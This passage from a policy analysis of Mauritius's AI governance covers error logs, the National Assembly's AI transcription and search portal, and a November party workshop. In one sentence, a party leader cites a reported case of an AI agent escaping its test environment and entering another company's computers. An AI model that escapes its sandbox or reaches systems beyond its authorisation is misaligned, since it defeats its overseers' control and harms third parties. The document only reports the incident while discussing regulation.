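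Tsipursky also recommends keeping a short log of errors and overrides. Organisations could use it to add checks where a system often fails and remove them where it has proved reliable. He suggests teaching these habits at the AI Innovation Lab, which would make the lab more relevant to the Guidelines, although its 24 seats would limit how many officials could attend. The Guidelines already ask for records of incidents and corrections, so the log would mostly put existing advice into a form that busy staff might use.

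### The National Assembly's own approach

The National Assembly has its own AI programme. *Towards the intelligent parliament* (2026), an article from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the global organisation of parliaments, praises it for setting up governance before introducing the technology. The assembly assigned responsibilities, planned how to manage risks and consult members and staff, and adopted principles such as transparency and human oversight.

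Its main project is a portal that searches parliamentary records for relevant passages and gives them to a model, which writes an answer. The portal will summarise debates, help members draft questions and analyse public responses to consultations. Another system transcribes debates as they happen. Reporters check every transcript and remain responsible for Hansard, the official record.

Transcription is a good place to start because the assembly can compare each draft with a recording and correct mistakes before publication. Analysing public consultations is riskier because a system that misread sarcasm or handled Kreol badly could give members a false impression of public opinion, and few would read the original responses to check.

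The assembly was still writing its formal AI policy when the article appeared in July, although the transcription system had already replaced manual work. "Governance first" therefore describes the assembly's principles and division of responsibilities better than its formal rules. The article is favourable throughout and gives no error rates. Even so, the assembly gave its reporters a clear task and the final say, and the government could do the same for the officials who will supervise DIVA.

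### The November workshop

On 22 November the Fron Militan Progresis held its workshop on AI in Quatre-Bornes, a town in central Mauritius. The participants were party activists, so it was not a public consultation. Besides energy and water, the party's commission on sustainable development wanted to discuss jobs, education, Mauritian identity and control over the country's digital systems.

Paul Bérenger, the party's leader, said there was no going back on AI, any more than on nuclear technology or climate change, and called for regulation. According to Le Mauricien, he cited a speech by Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, about an AI agent that had escaped OpenAI's test environment and entered another company's computers. His example concerns one of the weakest chapters of the FAIR Guidelines, because they set no specific limits on agents.

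The government has opened a lab, put more services online and budgeted for training, so Chetan Baboolall, the opposition leader, was too harsh in calling the strategy a publicity exercise. He has a better case on governance, since most of the bodies and documents that would support the Guidelines were still missing.

Avinash Meetoo, a digital strategist and party member, talked about using AI to translate texts for Mauritian readers. He said the workshop should lead to a report within two months, which would be late January 2027. The party could then contribute its proposals while the government is still working on its AI law.
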